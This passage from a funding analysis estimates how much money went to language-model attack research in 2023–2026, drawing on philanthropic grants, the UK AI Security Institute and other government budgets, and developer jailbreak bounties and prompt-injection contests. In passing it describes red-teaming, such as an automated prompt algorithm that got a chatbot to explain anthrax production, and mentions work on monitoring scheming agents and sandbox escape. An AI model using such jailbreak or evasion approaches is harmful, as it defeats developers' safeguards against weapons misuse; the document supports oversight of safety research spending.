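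If the four projects received equal amounts, Guo's would add 25% of the total to the narrow count, and Tramèr's would add 6% to 13%, depending on whether data poisoning counts along with prompt injection. Panda's is a defence, so it belongs only in the wide count, and Tomlin's belongs in neither. The narrow share would then be 31% to 38%. However, university grants vary in size, and the four projects may not account for all of the $12m. A range of 10% to 40% allows for a small red-teaming grant and for money that went to unrelated topics. Three of the four projects concern attacks or defences, so 25% to 75% is reasonable for the wide count.

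The entry has no end date either. If FAR.AI and its grantees spend the money over three years, the same length as the general support FAR.AI received that spring, 31 of the 36 months fall inside the period. That share is $10.3m, of which between $1.0m and $4.1m belongs in the narrow count.

FAR.AI's fundraising announcement reports over $30m in commitments during 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the SFF and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Adding that sum to the $28.7m grant would also count money twice, because most or all of the grant is already in it. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* lists another $6.65m from April 2025, for events and outreach. The other funders' share can't be estimated by subtraction, because Coefficient Giving's two grants total $35.3m and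 the announcement gives only "over $30m".

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund also supported FAR.AI. According to the Forum, the fund's backers include Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the SFF. Some of Schmidt Sciences' money may therefore have reached FAR.AI both directly and through the fund, so anyone totaling the grants needs to know which list each dollar came from.

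### Adding the recorded grants

The remaining grants to FAR.AI and Palisade are smaller. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* lists $2.16m over three years from April 2024. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (2024)* describes $2.4m for research that Ethan Perez would mentor but does not name the topics, so the narrow share could be anything from zero to perhaps a half, and the wide share could reach three quarters. Longterm Wiki lists five other grants to FAR.AI, totalling about $4.9m, and three to Palisade, totalling about $2.1m, from 2023 to 2025. The table uses the same shares for these as for the organisations' larger grants and assumes that both organisations spent the money by the end of 2026.

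| Grant | Amount | Part in 2023–2026 | Narrow share | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, research expansion (2025) | $28.68m | $12.74m | 5–40% | $0.64m–$5.10m | $1.91m–$8.16m |
| FAR.AI, regranting (2024) | $12.00m | $10.33m | 10–40% | $1.03m–$4.13m | $2.58m–$7.75m |
| FAR.AI, events and outreach (2025) | $6.65m | $5.82m | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| FAR.AI, alignment projects (2024) | $2.40m | $2.40m | 0–50% | $0–$1.20m | $0–$1.80m |
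| FAR.AI, general support (2024) | $2.16m | $1.98m | 5–40% | $0.10m–$0.79m | $0.30m–$1.27m |
| FAR.AI, five other grants | $4.87m | $4.87m | 5–40% | $0.24m–$1.95m | $0.73m–$3.11m |
| Palisade, general support (2025) | $2.12m | $1.77m | 5–40% | $0.09m–$0.71m | $0.88m–$1.59m |
| Palisade, three other grants | $2.06m | $2.06m | 5–40% | $0.10m–$0.82m | $1.03m–$1.85m |
| Total | $60.9m | $42.0m | | $2.2m–$14.7m | $7.4m–$25.5m |

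The dates and amounts in the table are public, apart from the assumed durations. The shares are judgements based on short descriptions, and they affect the narrow count far more than the assumptions about timing. The assumption about when Palisade spends its money changes that count by at most about $0.1m, while the share for FAR.AI's 2025 grant alone changes it by $4.5m.

The six smaller grants and the range for the 2025 call add up to about $3m to $21m on the narrow count and about $14m to $39m on the wide count. Palisade's 2025 grant may be counted twice, because it is within the call's size range and the call was open to existing non-profits that wanted general support. If it came through the call, the high end of the narrow count falls by up to $0.7m. FAR.AI's $28.7m grant is much larger than the call's usual maximum of $5m, so it probably came from outside the call.

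The call accounts for over a quarter of the high end, although its awards are unknown. Its size is also a judgement, and someone could replace this estimate with actual grants by matching the awards to database entries. This would not necessarily raise the total, because the awards might have gone mostly to interpretability.

### Smaller funders

The count so far relies almost entirely on Coefficient Giving. The other funders make many small grants, which are more likely to support one person's project than a whole organisation and are therefore easier to attribute if the funder publishes a description. Figures in Manifund's funder bulletin imply that AI safety grants in 2025 averaged about $370,000 at Schmidt Sciences (27 grants), $390,000 at the SFF (89 grants) and $26,000 through Manifund itself (234 grants). Coefficient Giving's average was about $1.8m.

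These three smaller funders gave roughly $51m in 2025. If 2% of that went to attack research, it would add about $1m, and 10% would add about $5m, less any overlap between funders. The SFF supports organisations that work on many risks, and Tallinn's stated priorities include legal restrictions on AI, so an attack research share based on FAR.AI's work would be too high for the SFF. Schmidt Sciences mostly funds academic research, where the share could be higher.

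The Long-Term Future Fund's spending on attack research has a firmer upper limit. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund is closing after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35m since 2017. The average grant was about $43,000, enough to support one researcher for a few months. Even if 5% of all its grant money went to attack research, the total would be about $1.7m, including some from before 2023. The fund's successor is starting with about $1m.

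CSET's funding is harder to count because FAR.AI names it as a principal supporter without giving an amount. Research centres like CSET also depend on donors, so any regrant from it would need to be traced to its original funder before it could be counted.

### What the lists omit

Some grants are missing because the funder chose not to publish them. Open Philanthropy used its own principles to decide which grants to include in its database, and Manifund does not know the total of Coefficient Giving's unpublished AI safety grants. Attack research may be more common among unpublished grants than published ones, since funders have some reason to keep quiet about work on breaking models, but it could equally be less common.

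Other grants appear late or change after publication. Good Ventures' entry for FAR.AI's 2024 general support shows that the amount was revised in July 2025, fifteen months after the award. Good Ventures' *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* lists one grant of $1,843,463 in May 2025, while Longterm Wiki's copy of the same entry lists two totaling $2,123,463. The $280,000 difference suggests that Coefficient Giving added a second grant later. Relying on the Good Ventures page alone would then undercount Palisade's support by 13%.

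Databases that copy other databases also omit grants. Beside its entry for the $28.7m grant, Longterm Wiki lists five "other grants" to FAR.AI, worth $4.9m. The list leaves out the $12m for regranting (which has its own page on the same site), the general support from 2024 and the $6.65m for events, which together come to more than $20m. These grants are probably missing because the recipient's name varies between records, such as "FAR AI" and "FAR.AI".

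The largest gap is the OpenAI Foundation's grants for what it calls AI resilience. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads the programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026) that the foundation was finalising more than $130m in these grants and would share them publicly soon. On 1 October 2026 the foundation's home page still offered his essay as the latest news on the programme. On the same day, the foundation did name 163 recipients of a separate $50m for community services, the arts and local journalism, in *Supporting Communities* (2026).

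Most of the $130m probably has nothing to do with attacks on language models. Three of the four areas Zaremba describes are biosecurity (detecting outbreaks and supplying protective equipment), cybersecurity for important systems whose owners can't afford good defences, and the effects of AI on young people. Only the fourth, AI model safety, is close to attack research. Its stated aims are independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to check that models behave safely in use, and research on alignment. An institution that evaluates models may well try to jailbreak them, but Zaremba does not mention jailbreaking.

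If model safety received a quarter of the money, $32.5m, and between 5% and 30% of that went to attack research, the commitment would be between $1.6m and $9.8m. The quarter assumes an even split, which is as weak a guess for the foundation as it was for the 2025 call, but nothing better is available. If the grants run for two years from July 2026, only a quarter of the commitment falls inside the period, which would add between $0.4m and $2.4m to the narrow count.

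The foundation's earlier giving matters less, because Manifund puts its AI safety grants for 2025 at zero. The foundation gave about $41m to more than 200 organisations that year, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The average of about $200,000 per organisation is consistent with the community fund it launched in 2025.

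The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since grown quickly. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in December 2026 that the foundation had approved $1bn in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million (*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026). Those totals cover every programme, including disease research, so they don't show whether funding for AI resilience is still close to $130m or has grown with the rest. US charities name the larger recipients of their domestic grants in their tax filings. The foundation's filing for 2025 reached the press in December 2026, and its filing for 2026 would appear in late 2027 on the same timetable.

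## Government budgets and programmes

Governments usually publish one budget for a whole institute. These budgets are larger than most philanthropic grants, but it is even harder to tell what they paid for. The largest one relevant to attack research is that of the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that tests AI models for serious risks. The institute also describes its attack team publicly, so it is possible to estimate roughly how much of its budget goes to attack research.

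### What the UK institute has received

The institute grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with an initial £100m. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute that November. Its parent ministry was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until 2026.

DSIT allocated the AI Security Institute £66m for the financial year 2025/26 (April 2025 to March 2026). In October 2025, DSIT promised it £240m for the spending period ending in March 2030 (*£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*). That period appears to cover four financial years, so the average is £60m a year. The institute says it receives £66m per financial year. Both annual figures can be right if the payments are uneven or if some money comes from outside the R&D budget.

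The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article from May 2026, reports that £360m of government money backs the institute. If that covers everything from 2023 to March 2030, subtracting the £66m and the £240m leaves £54m for the period to March 2025, about half of the initial £100m. Either the taskforce and the young institute underspent, or the £360m excludes some funding. The table uses £54m as the low figure for those years and £100m as the high one.

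| Period | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to March 2025 | £54m | £100m |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | £66m | £66m |
| April to December 2026 | £45m | £49.5m |
| Total | £165m | £215.5m |

The last row before the total counts nine months of either £60m or £66m. It leaves out a further £120m for the institute, which *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (The Straits Times) says the government announced on 24 October 2026. Spread evenly from November 2026 to March 2030, that money would add only about £6m before the end of 2026. The newspaper total of £360m is not the sum of the £240m and this £120m, because it was published five months before the £120m was announced. The same package included £100m for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, which belongs in neither count.

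All these figures are allocations. Actual spending, which the British government calls outturn, appears in departmental accounts after the year ends. According to the government's page on the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, ministers split that department's responsibilities between three departments in 2026, and the page on the *AI Security Institute* places the institute in the Cabinet Office. Anyone tracking the institute's spending will therefore have to switch to the Cabinet Office's accounts that year.

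The institute also receives support in kind. It has priority access to Britain's public AI computing programme, and developers let it test models before release. The computing programme cost more than £1.5bn, but many other researchers use its machines, so at most a small part of that sum should be added to the institute's budget.

### Who does the attacking

By July 2026 the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT's (2026) annual report and accounts. The institute names seven examples of its research areas, and only one, safeguards, is about whether a developer's defences against misuse hold up. An equal split of the £66m budget would give safeguards £9.4m, but there is no reason to think that the seven areas cost the same, and the list is incomplete. For example, it has no separate entry for the institute's work on chemical and biological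 weapons.

Job adverts are a better guide. In the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a general invitation to apply, the institute divides its Red Team into three sub-teams:

- The misuse team stress-tests safeguards, looks for new kinds of attack and builds automated attack tools.
- The control team tests the measures that developers use to stop an AI system from causing harm, and writes algorithms that find failures in them.
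- The alignment team looks for models that deceive people or sabotage work of their own accord.

The misuse team's work fits the narrow count best. Some of the control team's work also fits, because its staff look for ways around a developer's restrictions. The alignment team mostly studies what models do without an attacker, so the narrow count excludes its work.

Even the AI Security Institute's misuse team spends part of its time on defence. *Misuse Red Team*, an advert that closed in September 2026, lists seven topics on which the team has published. Three are attacks: automated attack algorithms, data poisoning, and attacks by third parties on agents. Three are defences: arguments that a set of safeguards is good enough, protection for services that let customers retrain a model, and filtering of training data. The seventh, misuse of agents, could be either.

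Some of the remaining time goes to testing. The Star describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. Only writing that algorithm counts as research.

The team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. At that speed, attacking all 30 models would have taken one person about a month. Other models and questions may have taken far longer, but the team probably spends most of its hours developing methods.

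### From the budget to attack research

The adverts list salaries but not headcount, so the size of the attack team is a guess. The team has two leaders, and The Star reported four experts at a single session, so six people is a reasonable low estimate. Fifteen is a generous high estimate, since it would be around a seventh of the technical staff and the institute has at least seven research areas.

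The low case assumes that the misuse team spends half its time on attacks, in line with its publications, and that nobody else works on them. The high case assumes that the misuse team spends 80% of its time on attacks and that a control team of ten spends half. The calculation then divides the whole budget, including the cost of computing and support staff, equally among technical employees.

| Step | Low | High |
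|---|---|---|
| Budget falling in 2023–2026 | £165m | £215.5m |
| People in the misuse team | 6 | 15 |
| Part of their time spent on attacks | 50% | 80% |
| Full-time equivalents, misuse team | 3 | 12 |
| Full-time equivalents, control team | 0 | 5 |
| Attribution share (out of 100 technical staff) | 3% | 17% |
| Attack research | £5.0m | £36.6m |
| The same in dollars, at $1.33 to the pound | $6.6m | $48.8m |

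Most of the gap between £5.0m and £36.6m comes from the share of the budget attributed to attack research. The high share is almost six times the low one, while the high budget is about 30% above the low one. The misuse team's headcount would narrow the range more than another year of accounts would, and a freedom of information request might produce it.

Dividing the institute's budget equally among its staff may overstate the cost of the attack team. The institute pays its research staff between £65,000 and £145,000, plus a pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary. At the middle grade, salary and pension come to about £128,000 a year before employer's taxes, so 100 technical staff would cost about £12.8m, or about a fifth of the £66m budget. The rest goes to policy and operations staff, computing, contracts, grants and overheads, and the attack team may use less than its proportional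 share of these.

Salaries and pensions alone would come to about £0.4m a year for three full-time researchers and £2.2m for seventeen, or between £1.2m and £6.8m over the roughly three years since the institute opened. These figures underestimate the total cost because they leave out managers and the computing time for automated attacks, but they show how much of the £36.6m depends on overheads.

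The figures are also based on the assumption that the attack team's share of the institute stayed constant. If the institute began with tests of dangerous capabilities and hired its attack team later, a smaller share of the early budgets should be counted as attack research.

Three of the seven research areas clearly qualify for the wide count: safeguards, cyber misuse, and autonomy, which includes whether models can copy themselves or evade control. Adding control and human influence makes five. This suggests shares of about 40% and 70%, or £66m to £151m ($88m to $201m). This measure is crude for the reasons given above, but the wide count must be several times the narrow one because most of the institute's testing is for dangerous capabilities.

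### The institute's grants

The institute also pays outside researchers. At least some of this money comes from the budget already counted, so adding it to the £165m or the £215.5m would count some money twice. The payments do show whether the attribution share should be higher or lower for the money spent outside the institute.

The Challenge Fund is the scheme closest to attack research. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives its size as £5m. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists awards of £50,000 to £200,000 per project, enough for 25 to 100 projects. The fund supports work on four challenges, and the institute names attempts to bypass safeguards among its concerns. If a quarter of the money went to safeguards, and half of that to finding attacks, the fund would have spent about £0.6m on attack research. The institute pays monthly in arrears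 against milestones, so its payments should match the work closely, which would make payment records unusually good evidence.

The Systemic Safety Grants probably added very little to spending on attack research. The government announced up to £8.5m for them in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*, and the institute selected 20 projects. The grants are meant to make society more resilient as AI spreads through hospitals, banks and power grids. A project on how a model's failure would affect a power grid, for example, is not research on attacks or on defences against jailbreaks.

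### Pooled money: the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is a larger scheme that the institute runs with other funders. The institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15m, and in the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* it announced another £12m, which brought the total to £27m. OpenAI gave £5.6m of this. The other backers fall into three groups:

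- **Public bodies:** the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, and two British research funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.
- **Charities, funds and others:** Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

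Some of this funding could be counted more than once. Schmidt Sciences' contribution may already be in Manifund's estimate of its giving, and OpenAI's £5.6m could also appear among developers' payments to outside researchers. The institute's description of itself mentions over £15m in grants, which is probably the project's launch funding. As with FAR.AI's regranting money, this report therefore counts the £27m once, here, and leaves the backers' contributions out elsewhere.

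Very little of the £27m seems to concern attacks. The institute describes three of the first 60 projects, and none of the three involves breaking a model's rules. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system whose reasoning people can check. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying incentive theory to the control of AI. Physicists at Stanford are trying to make training more predictable.

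The three example projects, out of 60, are weak evidence of how much funding went to attack research, because the institute picked them to show the range of the portfolio. Even a random draw of three would miss every attack project about 73% of the time if there were six. The share of funding attributed to attack research is therefore 0% to 10%. The institute planned a second round of applications, so some of the money will be spent after 2026. If half is spent by the end of that year, the narrow count increases by £0 to £1.35m ($1.8m). The wide count, which includes defences, increases by up to £2.7m ($3.6m) if the upper share is doubled to 20%.

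### The United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the American counterpart of the UK institute. The Star reports that CAISI will receive about $10m in 2026, roughly a ninth of the £66m that the UK institute states as its yearly funding.

The $10m figure has no breakdown. If CAISI and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, received the same amount in each of the three years from 2024, the total is $30m. Applying the British shares to that total would give $0.9m to $5.1m in the narrow count and $12m to $21m in the wide one. Those shares could easily be too high for CAISI, which also works on technical standards. At least some of its money pays for capability tests. SecureBio (2026), an organisation that assesses biological risks, mentions a CAISI award for developing biological threat evaluations,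 which count only in the wide total.

The SABER programme ("Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness") at DARPA, the US military's research agency, aims to build a red team for military AI. The Department of Defense wants to put fast-moving AI technologies into its systems, and these need to withstand battlefield conditions, according to DARPA's *SABER*. The programme is a weaker match for language model attack research than its purpose suggests, because the systems are mostly vehicles. According to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*, the red team will assess autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that could enter service within one to three years.

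In its answers to bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA expects one group of contractors to give the red team details of unmanned ground and air vehicles, and suggests that bidders set aside some money for equipment. Fooling a drone's camera is an attack on AI, but it does not make a language model break its developer's rules. Some of these vehicles may use language models to take orders or plan routes. If a tenth of the work concerned such models, every $10m spent on SABER would add $1m to the count, but the true share may be zero, so this estimate includes none of SABER's spending.

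The American figures are also incomplete. They leave out GARD, an earlier DARPA programme on defending machine learning against deception; AI Forge, which involves both DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF); the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme; and federal contracts for red-teaming language models. As with SABER, the share of each that went to language models would need to be determined before it could be added to a total.

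### The European Union, Canada and Australia

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, it planned a €9.08m tender for outside help assessing the risks of these models. Five of the tender's six lots cover specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post encouraging safety groups to bid, puts the weapons lot at €1.8m and the cyber lot at €2m.

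Most of the work in the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, concerns dangerous capabilities. The Commission asks contractors to hold workshops on how each risk could arise, set thresholds, and develop evaluation tools that only the Commission will have. FAR.AI leads the group that won the weapons lot. The group will supply threat models and benchmarks and assess advanced models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Only time spent finding new jailbreaks would belong in the narrow count.

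The €9.08m is the value of the tender, so the signed contracts may be worth less. SecureBio, a member of the winning group, announced the result in February 2026. If the contracts started that month and ran for three years, 11 of their 36 months would fall before the end of 2026. Counting that share of the weapons and cyber lots alone gives a low figure of about €1.2m for the wide count. If all six lots were one-year contracts, the usual minimum according to the post to bidders, the high figure would be €8.3m. Probably at most a tenth of that, €0.8m, paid for new attacks.

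The AI Office also has more than 140 staff of its own, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave these figures in a parliamentary answer reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The staff's job is to enforce the law, and there is no record of how many of them test models, so their salaries are better left out.

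The dataset on the history of AI safety lists announced budgets of C$50m over five years for Canada and A$29.9m over four years for Australia. If Canada spends evenly from the start of 2025 and Australia from the start of 2026, about C$20m and A$7.5m fall within the period, or roughly $19m together. Applying the British shares gives a narrow count of $0.6m to $3.2m. Using those shares is the weakest step in this section, because the Canadian and Australian institutes are newer and may work mainly by giving grants to others.

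### Adding the public budgets

| Source | Kind of record | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Allocations | $6.6m–$48.8m | $88m–$201m |
| Alignment Project | Pooled commitments | $0–$1.8m | $0–$3.6m |
| CAISI | Budget reported for 2026, assumed for earlier years | $0.9m–$5.1m | $12m–$21m |
| Canada and Australia | Announced budgets | $0.6m–$3.2m | $7.6m–$13.3m |
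| EU tender, at $1.15 to the euro | Value of the tender | $0–$1.0m | $1.3m–$9.6m |
| Total | | $8m–$60m | $109m–$249m |

Britain accounts for about four fifths of both the low and high estimates on the narrow count, so the total depends more on the guessed size of one team in London than on everything else in the table. None of the figures is a recorded payment. Some of the Alignment Project's money may also be counted in the rows for Britain, Canada and Australia, but on the narrow count this overlap is at most $1.8m, the project's entire amount.

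China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up institutes similar to the British one, but the table does not include them. It also leaves out SABER and the other American programmes, so the low total is more reliable than the high one.

Some spending on secret work may also be missing from these figures. The British institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, but its published budget still includes the cost. Spending by its partners could be missing altogether. A written government statement to the UK Parliament on the institute's change of name listed the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre among those partners. These bodies pay for any work they do on attacking language models from their own budgets, as do military and intelligence agencies in other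 countries.

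## What developers pay outside researchers

Developers of language models sometimes pay outsiders solely for attack research, by offering a stated sum to break a particular model. These payments are easy to classify, unlike government budgets, which rarely separate attack research from an institute's other work. They are hard to add up, though, because a company announces the reward before anyone has won it and may never publish what it paid. Developers also support outsiders through contests, grants and free computing, but the purpose of that support is less clear.

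### Jailbreak bounties

A bug bounty is a reward for outsiders who find and report flaws in a company's products. OpenAI and Anthropic offer bounties for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer a whole list of forbidden questions. In these programmes, the questions are mostly about biological and chemical weapons.

OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks by itself. It offered $25,000 to the first person to get ten answers out of the agent with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* offered the same two rewards, and testing started on 16 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025). For GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered $25,000 for five questions, according to its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

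In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6, and turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme. Researchers apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement, so their findings may never become public. The narrow count still includes this money because it covers unpublished research.

Anthropic at first offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. According to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, it later raised the maximum to $25,000 for a test of new filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run with HackerOne, which manages bug bounties.

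Anthropic also has a standing bounty for jailbreaks of models already in use. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, one aim is to encourage people to report publicly available jailbreaks through a single channel. A reward for reporting a jailbreak that is already circulating pays for information rather than research, so even if Anthropic published the programme's total, part of it might fall outside the narrow count.

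| Programme | Year | Top reward | Total of stated rewards | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype filters | Before February 2025 | $15,000 | Not stated | Nobody earned the top reward |
| Anthropic, public test | February 2025 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $55,000 |
| Anthropic, filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | $25,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | 2025 | $25,000 | $35,000 | Not stated |
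| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 2025 | $25,000 | $35,000 | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 2026 | $50,000 | $50,000 | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | 2026 | $50,000 | $50,000 | Not stated |

The OpenAI totals count each reward once and leave out the smaller awards that the company may give for partial success.

### What one bounty paid out

The public test of February 2025 is the only programme in the table with both an offer and a payout. From 3 to 10 February, anyone could try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes these filters, which the company trained on examples written by a model.

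On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to pass them with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight for five days, and then four entrants did in the last two. One won the $20,000 and another the $10,000. Anthropic also paid the remaining two a combined $25,000, although they had not qualified for either prize, which brought the total to $55,000.

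In the earlier bounty, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype of the filters. None found a universal jailbreak, so Anthropic did not pay the $15,000 top reward. The later public test took a similar amount of expert time, about 3,700 hours, but attacks succeeded and Anthropic paid $55,000.

A maximum reward is therefore a poor guide to spending. The payout depends on how many people succeed and on whether the company makes discretionary awards to those who nearly do. OpenAI limited its rewards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 to the first winner, which capped spending on the main prizes but not on discretionary awards. Anthropic offered $25,000 for "verified universal jailbreaks", in the plural, so it might have paid that amount several times or not at all.

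Payouts can also fall while effort rises. If a developer improves its filters, each jailbreak takes longer to find and fewer people earn a reward. OpenAI may have doubled its reward because jailbreaks had become harder to find, or because it thought a successful one would do more damage. Either way, the higher reward does not mean that OpenAI paid out more in total.

The payout is also a poor measure of the work done. Anthropic based its estimate of 3,700 hours on the 339 people who passed at least one question, and dividing $55,000 by those hours gives about $15 an hour. Hiring the same people at $100 an hour, a made-up but modest rate for specialists, would have cost $370,000. This report counts money and not unpaid time, so its total includes the $55,000. Bounties will therefore look very cheap when compared with the amount of attack work they produced.

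The $55,000 excludes Anthropic's in-house costs and any fee to HackerOne, which would have paid for administration rather than finding jailbreaks. Almost 14,000 people tried the test and held more than 800,000 chats with the model on Anthropic's computers. Staff also had to build an automatic grader and check its decisions.

### Contests and paid networks

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh start-up that tests models for developers, runs a website called Arena where people compete for prizes by making AI models break their rules. Its largest contest so far opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors, but does not include how much each developer contributed.

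Entrants attack AI agents by prompt injection, and Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November. Finding an injection that works on an unfamiliar scenario is attack research, so the prizes belong in the narrow count once Gray Swan pays them.

The $300,000 is probably closer to actual spending than a bounty's maximum is. If Gray Swan ranks the entrants, someone will come first even if every model holds up fairly well. But $300,000 is the amount offered, and some prizes may depend on results that nobody achieved.

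Gray Swan also invites its best entrants to work on tests for clients, and it runs private contests for developers in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. Some of these contests use models without safeguards. Attacking such a model is unlikely to involve a jailbreak, so part of what developers pay for private contests belongs only in the wide count. Developers' payments for the tests and private contests are part of Gray Swan's revenue. The sponsors' prize money may be too, and if so, a later count of testing firms' revenue would have to subtract it.

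The price of this work may be rising. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than tricking chatbots did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. When Arena opened in September 2024, its top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne, and contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. Fredrikson's company supplies skilled testers, so he has a commercial interest in describing them as scarce, but Anthropic's experience with its filters also suggests that jailbreaks now take more time.

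### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a fund for independent researchers through the Frontier Model Forum, starting with just over $10m. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (Google's former chief executive, through Schmidt Sciences) and Jaan Tallinn also contributed, so only part of each grant is developers' money. The Forum has not announced how much of the $10m came from the companies.

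According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the fund's main purpose was to support new evaluations and techniques for red-teaming models. The Forum's definition of red-teaming was broader than attack research. It covered a structured search for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure, which includes testing whether a model knows how to grow a pathogen, even if the test doesn't require getting past a refusal.

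The fund has distributed two rounds of grants, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. In the first, which began in April 2024, it approached researchers instead of taking open applications. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* lists three subjects for this round (evaluations, red-teaming and benchmarking) but no amounts, and leaves the recipients' names to a later announcement. The dataset on the history of AI safety records $9.2m in grants from the fund. The second round came to more than $5m, which leaves at most $4.2m for the first.

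The second round is better documented. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum named eleven recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, and two of their projects bear directly on red-teaming:

- Faculty AI's project is on automated red-teaming for biosecurity risks. It belongs in the narrow count only if its software searches for prompts that get a model past its refusals.
- FAR.AI's project is called "Quantifying the Safety-Adversary Gap in Large Language Models". The title suggests a comparison between what a model does with its safeguards working and what an attacker can get out of it. FAR.AI could do this with new attacks or with existing ones.

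The Forum did not publish the amount for either project. If the $5m were split equally, each recipient would get about $455,000, so the two projects would add between $0 and $0.9m to the narrow count.

Three more projects test dangerous capabilities and belong in the wide count. SecureBio is studying tasks that could help an agent cause large-scale harm, the University of Illinois is evaluating the hacking risks of agents that operate computers, and Nemesys Insights is running a benchmark and a study of how much AI helps people. Apollo Research's monitors for agents that scheme and Morgan State University's comparison of people doing cybersecurity work with and without AI could be counted or left out. The wide count includes five to seven of the eleven projects, or about $2.3m to $3.2m.

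Attack research would have received a third of the first round, or $1.4m, if the three subjects had equal shares and all the red-teaming was attack research, but it could also have received nothing. At least half of the money probably belongs in the wide count, because the round's main purpose was to evaluate risky capabilities.

### Other grants and pledges

OpenAI also committed a $7.5m grant to the Alignment Project, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. This is the same money as the £5.6m in the UK institute's account of the project, so it is already in the government total and is not added again here.

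Google DeepMind joined Schmidt Sciences and three other funders in a call for research on multi-agent safety, which concerns what happens when AI systems interact. Manifund reports that the five funders together offered up to $10m and that the call closed in August 2026. Some applicants may have proposed to study prompt injections that pass from one agent to the next, but Schmidt Sciences had announced no awards by 1 November, so the call counts as zero for now.

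Mercor announced a $5m fund in September 2026, with red-teaming methodology as one of six areas of interest. The others are misalignment, sandbox escape (a model breaking out of the closed system where people test it), evaluation awareness, interpretability, and oversight and control. An equal split would give red-teaming $0.83m. If Mercor spends that evenly over two years, about $0.1m will fall before the end of 2026. It may spend nothing by then, because choosing projects and signing agreements takes time.

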